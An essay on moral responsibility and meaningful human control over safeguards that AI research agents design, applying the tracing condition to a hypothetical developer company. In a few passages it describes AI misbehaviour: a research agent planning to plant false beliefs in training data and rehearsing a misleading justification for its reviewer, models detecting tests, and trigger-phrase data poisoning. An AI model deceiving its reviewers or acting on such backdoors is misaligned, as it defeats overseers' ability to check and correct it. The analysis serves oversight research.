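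The two-part version is the most useful for safeguards. Under the thin version, having one's name on a form would count as control. The version with endorsement would exclude a developer who knows exactly what a recipe can and cannot do and accepts that she will have to answer for it, but thinks the company should have waited for a better one. She seems as well placed as anyone to prevent harm.

### The drunk driver

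Philosophers of responsibility discussed tracing long before anyone applied it to machines. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe a man, Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. By then his reflexes are too poor for him to avoid the collision. He is still responsible, because he had control over whether to get drunk and knew, or should have known, what might follow. Tracing therefore requires an earlier moment when the person had control and could reasonably foresee the likely results. If somebody had secretly drugged Dan's tea, there would be no such moment, and he would not be to blame.

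The philosopher Manuel Vargas objected in 2005 that people often could not have foreseen what their earlier choices would lead to. *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (Timpe, 2011) retells his example of a boy called Jeff. At 15, Jeff turns himself into a jerk because he thinks girls like jerks. In middle age he has to lay off a group of long-serving employees and is very rude about it. Most people would blame him, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen that scene. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff only needed to be able to foresee that he would treat some people badly, not the details. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists Vargas among the philosophers who require a belief about exactly the kind of event that occurred.

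The hypothetical company faces the same dispute. Suppose it releases its model in March, and in September the model tells a bookkeeper that it has checked a tax return when it has not. No developer took part in that conversation or could have predicted it. But all of them could have foreseen that the model would sometimes misreport its own work, since they wanted the recipe to reduce such misreporting. Fischer and Tognazzini's view requires no more foresight than that. Without an explanation of the recipe, the developers cannot easily say when it will fail, but they can still know that it may. They would have a better excuse if the recipe had caused a very different harm that nobody had reason to consider.

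Timpe adds that the more serious a harm would be, the less likely it has to be before people are blameworthy for risking it. He imagines two jugglers in a busy train station. Alvin juggles expensive watches borrowed from passers-by, and Bertha juggles glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally unlikely to drop anything, but Bertha has to think much harder about the possibility. Developers of a filter against chemical weapons are in Bertha's position, so a low failure rate gives them less of an excuse than it would give developers of a filter against less serious harms.

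### The pilot and the duty to check

The drunk driver's case involves one person at two moments, but control over a machine usually involves many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use aviation to show how tracing can work among them. Modern airliners have collision-avoidance systems that steer the plane away from another aircraft. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system but can override it, for example when the other pilot is obviously overriding the system in his plane.

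At that moment the pilot has no time to find out whether the system works. Van den Hoven argues that the pilot must therefore check beforehand, or have somebody check for him, whether his equipment will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a collision he can no longer prevent. But a pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the equipment fails through no fault of his own, responsibility may trace back to them or to designers who did not properly understand the system.

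Van den Hoven's *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* treats the duty to check as an example of "meta-task responsibility", a responsibility to ensure that one can fulfil one's other responsibilities. This implies that designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, thinks this asks too much of individual users. An ordinary employee cannot find programming errors in an expert system, and if she hires a specialist, she cannot judge the specialist's work either. False information may also come from her superiors, so a junior employee could have a duty to investigate her boss. Rooksby concludes that in an organisation the duty to check the work of others falls first on the group, which can assign it to particular people.

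Her objection is persuasive for the company's customers, who cannot test a language model's honesty. It is weaker for the developers, who are specialists the company has assigned to do the checking. The developers also hold both positions in the aviation example, as designers of the model that customers use and as users of a recipe that AI agents designed.

The second position raises a difficulty that aviation does not. The pilot's equipment has human designers who owe him a chance to check it. Nobody can hold the agents that designed the recipe to that duty, so it has to pass to the people who set up the search. Chen and colleagues took on a similar duty when they made their agents write a short paper for each method, because no human could have checked so many methods by rerunning them. Developers who set up a search without such a requirement would make their own later checks harder and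 have less excuse for not understanding the result.

### Records of approval

The company could keep a perfect log of which agent proposed the recipe, which monitor passed the code, what the recipe scored on each test, and which executive approved the release and when. Anyone could then trace the model's behaviour to a human within minutes. This would satisfy the thin wording in the 2018 abstract but not parts (a) and (b), because the log would not show that the executive understood what she approved.

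Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe how such approvals come about in software companies that use AI agents to write code. Automated checks run on each change, and a human then has to approve it. They distinguish a person's authority over a decision, which is her formal right to make it, from her capacity, which is her ability to work out in the time available what the change does and how it could fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when somebody has made a decision but nobody had both authority and capacity:

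vacuum(D) ⇔ D occurred, and no one had both authority over D and capacity for D.

They expect this to happen when agents produce changes much faster than people can examine them. The reviewer still has to approve each change, but she no longer has time to read it, so she looks at whether the automated checks have passed. The record is the same whether she studied the change for an hour or just saw that the checks had passed. Adding more automated checks can make this worse, because they give her more signals to rely on but no more time to read the change.

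Romanchuk and Bondar argue from the structure of such workplaces and offer no measurements, but an example shows how a company could get into this position. At the pace of Chen and colleagues' agents, a company that ran searches on ten failures at once could produce ten new recipes every two days. If one person needs three days to study the evidence for each recipe, ten recipes take 30 person-days, so the company would need 15 full-time reviewers to keep up.

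It could avoid this by using fewer recipes. Most of the 150 candidates in the running example never leave the laboratory, and people have to make only one decision about release. Romanchuk and Bondar recommend a similar change, in which a person owns a whole batch of changes or a whole system instead of approving hundreds of items separately. Logs can then help that person understand what she is releasing, but only if she has time to read the parts that matter.

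The words "in a position to understand" leave a loophole. Suppose the executive has a clear report on the recipe's weaknesses and never opens it. On a literal reading, she still meets part (a), because she is in a position to understand them. Philosophers would call her failure to read the report a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant when she later does wrong. It may well make her blameworthy for the resulting harm. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that tracing is not only for finding someone to blame after an accident. They want there always to be people in the chain who are able and motivated to prevent one. An executive who doesn't know about a weakness won't act on it, so the condition serves its purpose only if somebody actually uses the opportunity to understand.

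### Programmers who know and commanders who care

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which a weapon is out of control even though everyone involved is competent or conscientious in some way. The programmers are well aware of the weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. The programmers meet part (a) of the condition and the commanders meet part (b), but nobody meets both, and the two philosophers conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

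The condition requires both parts of the same person for good reason. The programmers can see the danger but don't think it is their job to act on it, while the commanders would act but don't see the danger. So nobody stops the harm, even though nobody intends it. The case is therefore also a control gap, which would exist even if a court later found someone to punish.

A commander can easily overestimate a weapon. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the general's staff could switch it off at once. An official procedure may require the general to assess all this, but it does not make her able to. Part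 (b) can fail too, because people who depend on computers for their decisions may feel less responsible for the results.

A person could meet both parts of the tracing condition and still be unable to do anything. A junior programmer, for example, could know the weapon's limits and feel fully answerable for what it does, but have no say in whether anyone uses it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues fill this gap by proposing that a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system. The person who satisfies the tracing condition should therefore also be able to delay or refuse a release, or at least get a hearing from somebody who can.

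### Down the developers' chain

None of these writers considers the people behind an AI-made safeguard individually, but the tracing condition's two parts are easy to apply to the hypothetical company. The roles that matter most are those of the metric's designer, the AI researcher that found the recipe, the reviewer who examined it, and the executive who approved its release.

The metric designer knows what the deception benchmark measures and what it leaves out. She may know, for instance, that nearly all its questions are about calculations. That knowledge is an important part of (a), but she may have no idea how the trained model behaves in other conversations. She is also likely to fail (b), because she built a measuring instrument and may think that only its users are responsible for what they do with the score. She might not work for the company. Chen and colleagues scored their agents'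 methods on public benchmarks, and the creators of such a benchmark may never learn that a company has used it to choose a safeguard.

The AI researcher has probably processed more information about the recipe than anyone else, since it wrote the code and had access to the results of earlier attempts. But it may not be a single, lasting researcher. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, every attempt began in a fresh session, and the agent's only personal record of its earlier work was a file of notes. However much the AI understands, it cannot be the human that the definition requires.

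The reviewer comes closest to meeting (a). If she does her job well, she knows how many attempts the agents made, which held-out tests the recipe passed, which kinds of conversation nobody tested, and what the recipe did to the model's other abilities. Whether she meets (b) depends largely on how the company describes her job. If it asks her only whether the code follows the rules, she may answer that correctly and leave the rest to the executive. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, no human held this role either, because an AI monitor approved the code before each method ran. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a company that did the same would lose the person most likely to understand the recipe.

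The executive meets (b) more clearly than anyone, since she signs the release and knows that journalists, regulators and customers will come to her if the model deceives people. She is weaker on (a), because she may have seen only one slide, which reported that the recipe reduces deception on every test. A similar slide about Chen and colleagues' methods could truthfully have reported improvements on all ten failures without mentioning that the models had become worse at following instructions.

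So the reviewer and the executive can easily end up like the programmers and the commanders. To prevent this, the company can tell the reviewer that she will share the blame for a bad release and give her the power to delay one, or it can make the executive study the evidence until she knows the recipe's limits as well as the reviewer does. Either would give the company one person who meets (b) and knows what the tests have shown. Whether she also meets (a) depends on whether someone can understand what a safeguard does without knowing why it works.

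### Why the AI researcher cannot take the human's place

If the agents do understand why their recipe works, and better than any human does, it may seem arbitrary to ignore that understanding just because they are not human. People rely on experts all the time. Rooksby points out that most of us cannot check the theory of relativity or our own mechanic's work, and she does not think that this dependence removes our responsibility. She discusses French police officers who shot and killed the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly listed as stolen. Even if they had no choice but to believe the computer, they could have chosen a less deadly response.

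Her example shows that the executive can be responsible for how she uses the agents' advice, but not that their understanding counts as hers. A human expert she relies on is another person in the chain who can meet both (a) and (b), but if the advice comes from an agent, there may be nobody behind it who meets either.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that no human understands and endorses to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to someone's reasons but not to her own. The company is in a similar position if only the agents know what the recipe will make the model do. Its model may behave well, and for good reasons, but no person at the company has examined those reasons or could notice if they changed.

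The agents' understanding can still help if they pass it on, but a human colleague's explanation is easier to test. Baum and colleagues note that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he has misunderstood. A conversation with an AI agent may not change how it is disposed to act. The agent may also shape its explanation to get approval. One of Chen and colleagues' agents planned to put wrong beliefs into its training data, much as a benchmark did, and worked out beforehand how to defend this to the reviewer as something more general. An agent's explanation therefore contributes to (a) only as far as a human can check it, for example by testing a prediction based on it.

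A future AI system might be a moral agent that people could properly blame. The company could then hold the AI to account, but this would not give any human control over the safeguard. Anyone who thought accountability was enough would have to argue that human control is no longer necessary, which is different from claiming that the company has it.

### Whether a team can meet the condition together

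No single person understands every part of an airliner, yet airliners still seem to be under human control. This suggests that a team might meet the tracing condition even if no member meets it alone.

The definition rules this out because it requires at least one human who meets both parts. Together, the programmers and the commanders have all the understanding and all the sense of responsibility that the condition requires, but the weapon is still out of control, so adding up what different people know and feel is not enough. If the programmers had told the commanders what the weapon could not do, and the commanders had believed them, the commanders would have met both parts.

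The airliner is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because part (a) is about what a system can do and what effects it may have. A chief engineer can know how a plane behaves in a storm without being able to design its radar. She learns much of this from colleagues and takes many details on trust. Most companies could meet the condition by making sure that a team gives one person this kind of understanding.

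But the evidence for some safeguards may be too specialised for one person to judge, even with help. Rooksby would say that the duty to check then belongs to the group, and she admits that this may leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster. A company could reduce that problem by giving each specialist a veto over the release and making clear that they will have to answer for their part of the evidence. Anyone who saw a danger in their field would then have the motive and the power to stop the release. This arrangement would achieve much of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want from the condition, although it does not meet the definition as written.

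The arrangement fails when noticing a danger requires combining two specialists' knowledge. Suppose a statistician estimates how often the model will deceive people, assuming that it cannot tell a test from real use. A colleague who studies the model's internal workings has found signs that it can, but does not know that the statistician assumed otherwise. Neither has any reason to use her veto. To catch the mistake, at least one person has to know what assumptions each piece of evidence depends on and how the pieces fit together, even if she could not have produced any of the evidence herself.

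## How much a developer must understand

Suppose the company's reviewer has studied all the evidence about its recipe and accepts that people may blame her if the model deceives them, but she cannot explain why the recipe makes the model more honest. Whether she meets part (a) of the tracing condition depends on what it takes to "understand" a system's capabilities and possible effects.

The word has three plausible readings:

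- On the effects reading, she must know what the safeguard does, where it fails and what happens when it fails.
- On the causes reading, she must know why it works.
- On the inquiry reading, she must be able to find out why it works, with the time and tools she has.

A person can know what something does without knowing how it works, and the reverse is also possible. A nurse may know that a drug damages the liver without knowing any chemistry, and a chemist may know exactly how the drug acts on nerve cells without knowing about the liver damage.

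### Knowing what the safeguard does

The wording of part (a) favours the effects reading. A system's capabilities are what it can do, and its possible effects are what may happen when people use it. Neither term refers to how the system works internally. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask that officers who deploy autonomous weapons have "a sound understanding of the function, capabilities, and limitations" of the technology. A general with good advice from engineers could work through the questions they take from Dan Saxon without learning how the software distinguishes a tank from a lorry.

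European law uses similar terms. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools "available". The word "available" suggests that overseers should use an explanation if there is one, but the article does not make an explanation a condition of oversight.

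Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a deadline of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

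Even then, the article would not settle the company's case, because it concerns people who oversee a high-risk system in use, whereas the developers choose a training recipe for a general model before release. But if a customer builds the model into a hiring tool, somebody will have to describe the tool's limitations to its overseers, and that description can be no better than what the developers know.

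The argument for the effects reading goes as follows:

1. People need enough understanding of a system to foresee the harm it may do and act to prevent it.
2. To foresee harm from a safeguard, they have to know what it does in the circumstances of its use, how often it fails there and what follows.
3. They can learn this from tests, audits and records without knowing why the safeguard works.
4. So they can understand a safeguard, in the sense that control requires, without being able to explain it.

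The first premise fits the purpose of the tracing condition, which is to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. The argument is weakest at its third premise. Tests show where a safeguard has failed, but to know its limitations, the reviewer must also be able to tell whether it would work in a new situation. If the company has tested its model on typed office conversations and a customer connects it to a telephone line, she can say only that nobody has tested this use.

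A defender of the effects reading can answer that understanding a system's limitations includes knowing where one's knowledge of it ends. This answer holds as long as the company can keep the model's use within the range it has tested.

On the effects reading, the reviewer understands the recipe well enough to make the narrow claim about checked calculations, which its tests support, but not to make a claim about deception in general.

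### Knowing why it works

The 2018 paper also contains support for a stricter view. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive the tracing condition from ownership, which requires a person to "properly understand and endorse the mechanism" that leads to her action. They also treat an autonomous system as part of that mechanism, so ownership seems to require understanding the system too.

In *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, the philosopher Michele Loi suggests that outsiders could recognise such understanding in someone who wrote a paper with AI by looking for places where the writer corrected the AI's drafts or overrode its suggestions, and for signs that the writer can explain and defend the argument. The company's developers would do badly on this test, because they can defend their recipe only by pointing to its scores. But a philosophy paper consists of reasons, so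 understanding it requires seeing why its conclusion is supposed to follow, whereas a training recipe is a means to an effect and works equally well whether or not anyone can argue for it.

A better argument for the causes reading starts from the need to predict failures:

1. A developer who answers for a safeguard must be able to anticipate its failures in conditions that differ from the tests.
2. Whether it fails in new conditions depends on which features of the old ones its success relied on.
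3. Test results from the old conditions often fit several different ideas about what those features were.
4. So she often has to know why the safeguard works in order to know where it will fail.

*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a program that has learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus mutates quickly, so these symptoms may be less common among infected people a few years later. Doctors who know that the program relies on them can expect it to get worse, while those who know only its past accuracy will discover the problem after it has missed patients.

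The company's recipe could surprise its developers in the same way. Perhaps it taught the model to consult the log of its own actions before reporting that it had checked something, or perhaps it made the model more cautious about numbers in general. Both explanations fit the results, since every test ran with a complete log. Now the product team wants to delete old log entries to save memory. If the model relies on the log, this change will bring the false reports back. The developers could test the model with a shortened log, but they would first have to suspect that the log matters. Knowing why the recipe works would help the developers choose which tests to run.

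This argument shows only that some knowledge is often needed, and that knowledge is modest. The doctors need to know that the program relies on cough and fever, but not how its weights combine them. Anyone who demands a full explanation of how a safeguard works needs a further argument, and there are three reasons to doubt that a good one exists.

One is that the weights of every language model are opaque, so the requirement could not distinguish AI-made safeguards from others.

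Explanations can also be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually refuted the theory, but by then many women had undergone a much more drastic operation than they needed. A false theory is not knowledge of why something works, as a defender of the causes reading can point out, but the surgeons could not tell that theirs was false until somebody ran the trials. A developer with a convincing story about her recipe is in the same position, and the story may make her less careful about testing.

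Finally, the question "why does it work?" has no natural end. A car slows down because pads grip the brake discs, the pads grip because of friction, and friction depends on forces between atoms. Drivers and mechanics stop at the level that answers their practical question. The causes reading needs a stopping point too, and a sensible one for developers is the set of features on which the safeguard's success depends.

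If the causes reading requires a full explanation, the company's developers fail it. They also currently fail the modest version, because they do not know what the model's honesty depends on. But they could meet that version by running more experiments, perhaps without ever explaining the weights.

### Control over scientific tools

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti adapts both the tracking and tracing conditions to scientific tools. His tracing condition requires at least one scientist to be able to follow how a tool works, by the standards of their discipline. Biologists can do this for the polymerase chain reaction, a standard technique for copying DNA, because they can explain how each step led to the final result. The condition fails if nobody can understand how a tool's behaviour unfolds. This requirement is close to the causes reading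 and stricter than the 2018 wording.

One of Ratti's examples resembles an AI-made safeguard, because in both cases a machine takes over a step of the design that experts used to carry out and could explain. In psychiatric research on brain images, a psychiatrist typically helps choose what a program should measure, such as the thickness of the cortex. Programs can now construct their own measures, and it is then hard to tell whether these relate to anything psychiatrists consider relevant.

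But Ratti argues that the harm opacity does depends on what scientists are trying to achieve, and does not conclude that they lose control. A cancer biologist who wants to explain how a tumour develops needs a model whose parts correspond to genes, proteins and processes, and a large neural network does not provide one. If she wants only to sort tumours into molecular types, she can compare the network's answers with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti makes this point about tracking, but it also applies to understanding, because a person needs to understand a tool only as well as her purpose requires.

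The developers' purpose lies somewhere between the biologist's two. They don't need a scientific theory of honesty, but opacity is a bigger problem for them than for someone who sorts tumours. The biologist can compare each new tumour with independent measurements, whereas the developers want to know how the model will behave in conversations that haven't happened yet.

In Ratti's account, control comes in degrees, though he leaves open whether Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think of it as all or nothing. Scientists keep at least partial control over an opaque program because they choose the problem, the data and the measure of success, and must decide what to do when these choices conflict. For example, the most representative medical data may come from poor areas whose records have many gaps.

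Understanding a safeguard can be a matter of degree in the same way. A developer may know only its measured effects. She may then learn which steps of the recipe produce those effects, which features of a conversation the model responds to, and perhaps one day how the weights produce the effects. The company's developers know only the measured effects so far. If they could learn one more thing, it should be which features the model responds to, because that would help them most in predicting failures.

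Ratti also warns that tools can change what people aim for. Biologists have traditionally wanted to explain mechanisms, but machine learning is better at prediction and classification, so biologists who adopt it tend to prioritize these instead. Automated alignment research could change developers' aims in a similar way. A company with a steady supply of recipes that score well has little reason to spend months finding out why one of them works, and its developers may gradually stop seeing this as part of their job.

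### Being able to find out

Under the 2018 definition, a person does not have to understand the system already. It is enough if she is "in the position to understand" it. Read strictly, the phrase covers only the system's capabilities and possible effects. But someone who thinks that control requires knowledge of causes could use it to defend the company:

1. A person who is in a position to understand a safeguard meets part (a), even if she does not understand it yet.
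2. She is in that position if she has the access, skills, time and tools to reach an understanding.
3. The developers have all of these, because they can read the recipe and experiment on their own model.
4. So they meet part (a), although none of them can explain why the recipe works.

The third premise is plausible for the AI-made methods that researchers have published so far. Suppose the recipe has ten steps and the developers want to know which ones matter. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to switch the steps on or off. At half an hour each, roughly what Chen and colleagues allowed for training a small model, all the runs would take 512 hours on one processor, or about ten hours on 50. A single run on a commercial-size model might take days, so the developers could run only a few combinations. Even a complete set of results would show which steps matter without showing why. Training agents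 for legibility might make it easier to find out why.

Nobody knows whether an investigation will succeed until someone has carried it out, so a developer who says "we could find out" is predicting a scientific result. If the recipe exploits patterns for which people have no concepts, she was never in a position to understand it, even if she sincerely believed she was. She can prove she was in that position only by doing the work, and by then she understands the recipe and no longer needs the inquiry reading.

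Developers also need enough time to understand the recipe. If the study would take three weeks and the company releases the model on Friday, nobody can understand the recipe before the release. Being able to understand it also prevents no harm if nobody makes the effort, as with the executive who leaves a clear report unopened.

The company's developers probably pass on the inquiry reading, since their recipe is readable and no one has tried very hard to explain it. But this test is too easy, because they would pass even if they never planned to investigate. The ability to investigate is still a useful supplement to knowledge of effects. After an unexplained failure, developers can look for the cause instead of guessing if they have kept the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model.

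### The toss of a coin

Everyday machines are poor tests of the three readings. A driver knows what her brakes do but not why they work. An engineer somewhere knows both, and the tracing condition requires only one such person in the chain. Cases where nobody has the explanation, or where having one seems to make no difference, are more useful.

The simplest example is the coin toss that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention. A doctor with one dose of a medicine and two patients who need it equally might toss a coin to choose between them. The result depends on the force of her thumb, the spin and the air, and she cannot explain why the coin lands heads. But she knows that the two results are about equally likely and that nothing about the patients affects the toss, and she is accountable for deciding this way.

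The effects reading explains why the doctor can be responsible for using the coin. If she also had to know why this toss came up heads, nobody could be responsible for using a coin. The inquiry reading doesn't help, because a slow-motion film might explain the toss afterwards, but too late to inform her decision. The case tests only the tracing condition. A coin does not respond to anyone's moral reasons, so the doctor can be fully responsible for relying on it without having meaningful human control over which patient it picks.

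The case is harder for the effects reading if the coin is replaced with a sealed box that displays "left" or "right" when someone presses a button. In 10,000 trials, each answer came up about half the time and in no particular order. The box could contain a source of random noise, which will go on producing answers like these. But the trial records would look the same if it contained a clerk who has been choosing at random and will stop doing so when he sees a relative's name.

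The doctor who tosses a coin knows more about it than its record. She knows what kind of thing it is, so she knows it cannot recognise a patient or notice that the stakes have gone up. This small amount of causal knowledge is easy to overlook because it is so ordinary. Developers with an unexplained safeguard are closer to the person with the box. They have a long record but do not know what kind of process produced it, which is a serious gap for a model that may be able to tell when someone is testing it.

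### Medicines that nobody could explain

For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century and are still uncertain why it helps. *Data over dialogue* (2025) gives further examples, including penicillin, the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) and a common class of antidepressants. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used such cases to argue that medicine can accept opaque AI systems if careful testing shows they are accurate. In his view, critics of such systems demand a kind of explanation that doctors often lack for their own decisions.

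Ratti and Zuchowski examine what doctors know instead. Researchers learn much more from a programme of drug trials than that a drug works. They learn which dose to give, how often and with what, which patients benefit and which must not take the drug, what improves and for how long, and the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful. London and his colleague Jonathan Kimmelman call this information an "intervention ensemble" and regard it as the real product of the research, since a chemical heals nobody unless people use it correctly. With this information, a doctor can judge whether her patient is similar enough to the patients in the trials.

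Ratti and Zuchowski propose something similar for machine learning. Developers would record the circumstances in which they built a system, the data they used, which performance measures they chose and why, and which uses their evidence supports. For the company's recipe, the record would list the models and languages the developers tested, how long the conversations were, and what they counted as deception. A reviewer who knew all this would satisfy the effects reading about as well as anyone could.

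Medicine is therefore good evidence that people can responsibly rely on something nobody can explain, but safeguards differ from medicines in ways that limit the comparison.

A drug's results are often easy to measure. A patient can report that her headache has gone, and a laboratory can confirm that an infection has cleared. The company wants honesty but measures a benchmark score, so its recipe is more like a drug that improves a laboratory reading that doctors hope is related to health.

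Errors in medicine are also easier to contain. Drug trials begin with a few people, and a doctor who sees a bad reaction can stop the treatment. If a company releases a model to everyone at once, a flaw in its training appears in every conversation of the relevant kind. The company can withdraw a model that misreports calculations, and the damage by then may be tolerable, but withdrawing a highly capable model that has been scheming may come too late.

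A tablet has the same chemistry in a trial as in a patient's kitchen, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), drugs typically have a stable composition, but AI systems change with updates and with their surroundings. The paper accepts that researchers can establish that a system is effective without knowing its "active ingredient". However, their result may soon be out of date. If a company applies the same recipe to a new model in September, its tests from March are only weak evidence about how well the recipe will work on that model.

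*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the comparison with drugs where only medical outcomes matter, but adds a reason for understanding that is unrelated to prediction. Patients also want answers to important questions about their treatment, which an opaque system cannot give them. Someone whose harmless request a filter has blocked may also want to know why, and developers who know only the filter's error rates could tell her only how often this happens.

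The inquiry reading has an awkward consequence for medicine. Doctors in 1910 could examine aspirin, give it to patients and ask chemists for advice, but they were not in a position to understand why it worked, because the tools to discover its mechanism did not exist yet. Nor could they know how long reaching that understanding would take. If they prescribed aspirin responsibly, it was because of what they knew about its effects.

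The comparison with medicines such as aspirin therefore supports the effects reading for safeguards whose failures people notice soon and can correct. It gives the least support to a company defending a safeguard against scheming.

### Acting on someone else's reasons

Manipulation, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count as a failure of ownership, raises a different problem for the effects reading. If somebody secretly conditioned a judge to give harsh sentences to defendants from a certain town, she might notice the pattern in her past cases and correctly predict that it would continue. She would then know what she does and how it affects the defendants. But the sentences would not be hers in the way that responsibility requires, because she would be serving another person's purpose without knowing it.

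We hold ordinary judges responsible even though no judge knows how her brain produces her decisions. The conditioned judge's ignorance of why she decides as she does therefore supports the causes reading less than it seems to. She lacks the more specific knowledge that someone else put the tendency there for a purpose she has never examined. A brain scan that explained every step of her reasoning but left out this fact would not help her.

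For a safeguard, the corresponding knowledge is whose aims shaped it. Suppose someone has tampered with the training data so that the company's model is honest except when a message contains a particular phrase. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the phrase, and the recipe would have the same scores and known failures as a clean one. A human attacker could do this, and so could an AI agent with its own aim. The reviewer therefore needs to know who could alter the data and the code, what the agents tried during the search, and whether any of them tried to mislead the monitors. She can learn much of this without being able to explain the recipe.

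The inquiry reading is the least convincing one in the judge's case. Suppose the person who conditioned her left notes in an unlocked drawer in the next room. She could then find out what happened to her, but that does not make the sentences she hands down her own while she has not read the notes.

### Proofs too long to read

People can sometimes have a guarantee without an explanation. In formal verification, someone states precisely what a program should or should not do, then writes a proof that the program meets those requirements in a language a computer can check. The checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. People who trust the checker don't need to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

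Formally verifying software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by feeding them huge numbers of varied inputs. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted existing tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the compiled programs fail.

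Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 25 years to read them all. So no one person follows the whole argument, but the result is much stronger than any test result because it holds for every input in the stated range. While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed. One of them, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

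This weakens the main argument for the causes reading, that developers need to know why a safeguard works so they can predict how it will behave in situations they have not tested. Within the range a proof covers, they already know how the program will behave, and an explanation would not make the prediction more reliable.

Somebody still has to understand what the proof establishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 specified entry points, the places where a test hands data to a library. They show that the program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). They apply to inputs below the size limit and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

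A library proven to always exit normally can still return a wrong answer or give a password to the wrong person. Even a useless program that ignores its input and stops at once would exit normally every time. Anyone who reads "formally verified" as "secure" therefore misunderstands what the system can do, even if the proof is perfect. Claude also proved a more ambitious property, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib conforms to its published specification. A person has to know the specification to understand what that means.

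In mathematics, the property is sometimes easy to understand even when the proof is enormous. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand what the proof establishes, and a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true can study the 129 pages that Andrew Wiles published in 1995.

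Nobody knows how to state "this model does not deceive its users" in terms that a proof checker could use. The company could prove something narrower. It might put a small program between the model and the user that lets the sentence "I have checked this calculation" through only if the log contains a record of a check, and then prove that the program always follows this rule. The developers would fully understand this guarantee, including what it leaves out. The model could still write "these figures are right" without having checked them, or carry out a worthless check.

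### Comparing the readings

The effects reading gives the most sensible verdicts on the coin, the medicines and the proofs, but it must include some knowledge that no performance record contains. The sealed box and the COVID-19 program suggest that when a safeguard will face conditions that neither tests nor a proof have covered, a developer should know what its success depends on. The conditioned judge suggests that she should also know whose aims shaped the safeguard. Knowing both is much less than having a full explanation. The company's reviewer could acquire this knowledge for the claim about calculations, but she does not have all of it yet.

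| Case | Knowing what it does | Knowing why it works | Being able to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | Yes: the doctor knows the odds and that nothing about the patients affects them | No for the single toss, although she knows what kind of thing a coin is | Only afterwards, when it no longer helps |
| A medicine with an unknown mechanism | Yes, for the doses and patients that trials have covered | No | Not until the right tools exist, which may take decades |
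| A manipulated judge | Yes, although her reasons are not her own | No: she does not know who gave her the tendency, or what for | Yes, if the evidence is within reach, but this does not make her decisions her own |
| A machine-checked proof | Yes, if people understand the property and its assumptions | No | Yes for any single step, but not for the whole proof |
| The company's recipe | Yes for reports about checked calculations, no for deception in general | No, although experiments could show what its success depends on | Probably, but nobody can be sure without trying |

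## Monitoring, limits on use and the power to withdraw

Because the company's developers don't know what their recipe's success depends on, they can't predict where it will stop working. Once the model is in use, they can partly make up for this by watching for failures, using the model only in conditions where they have tested it, and withdrawing the recipe if it goes wrong.

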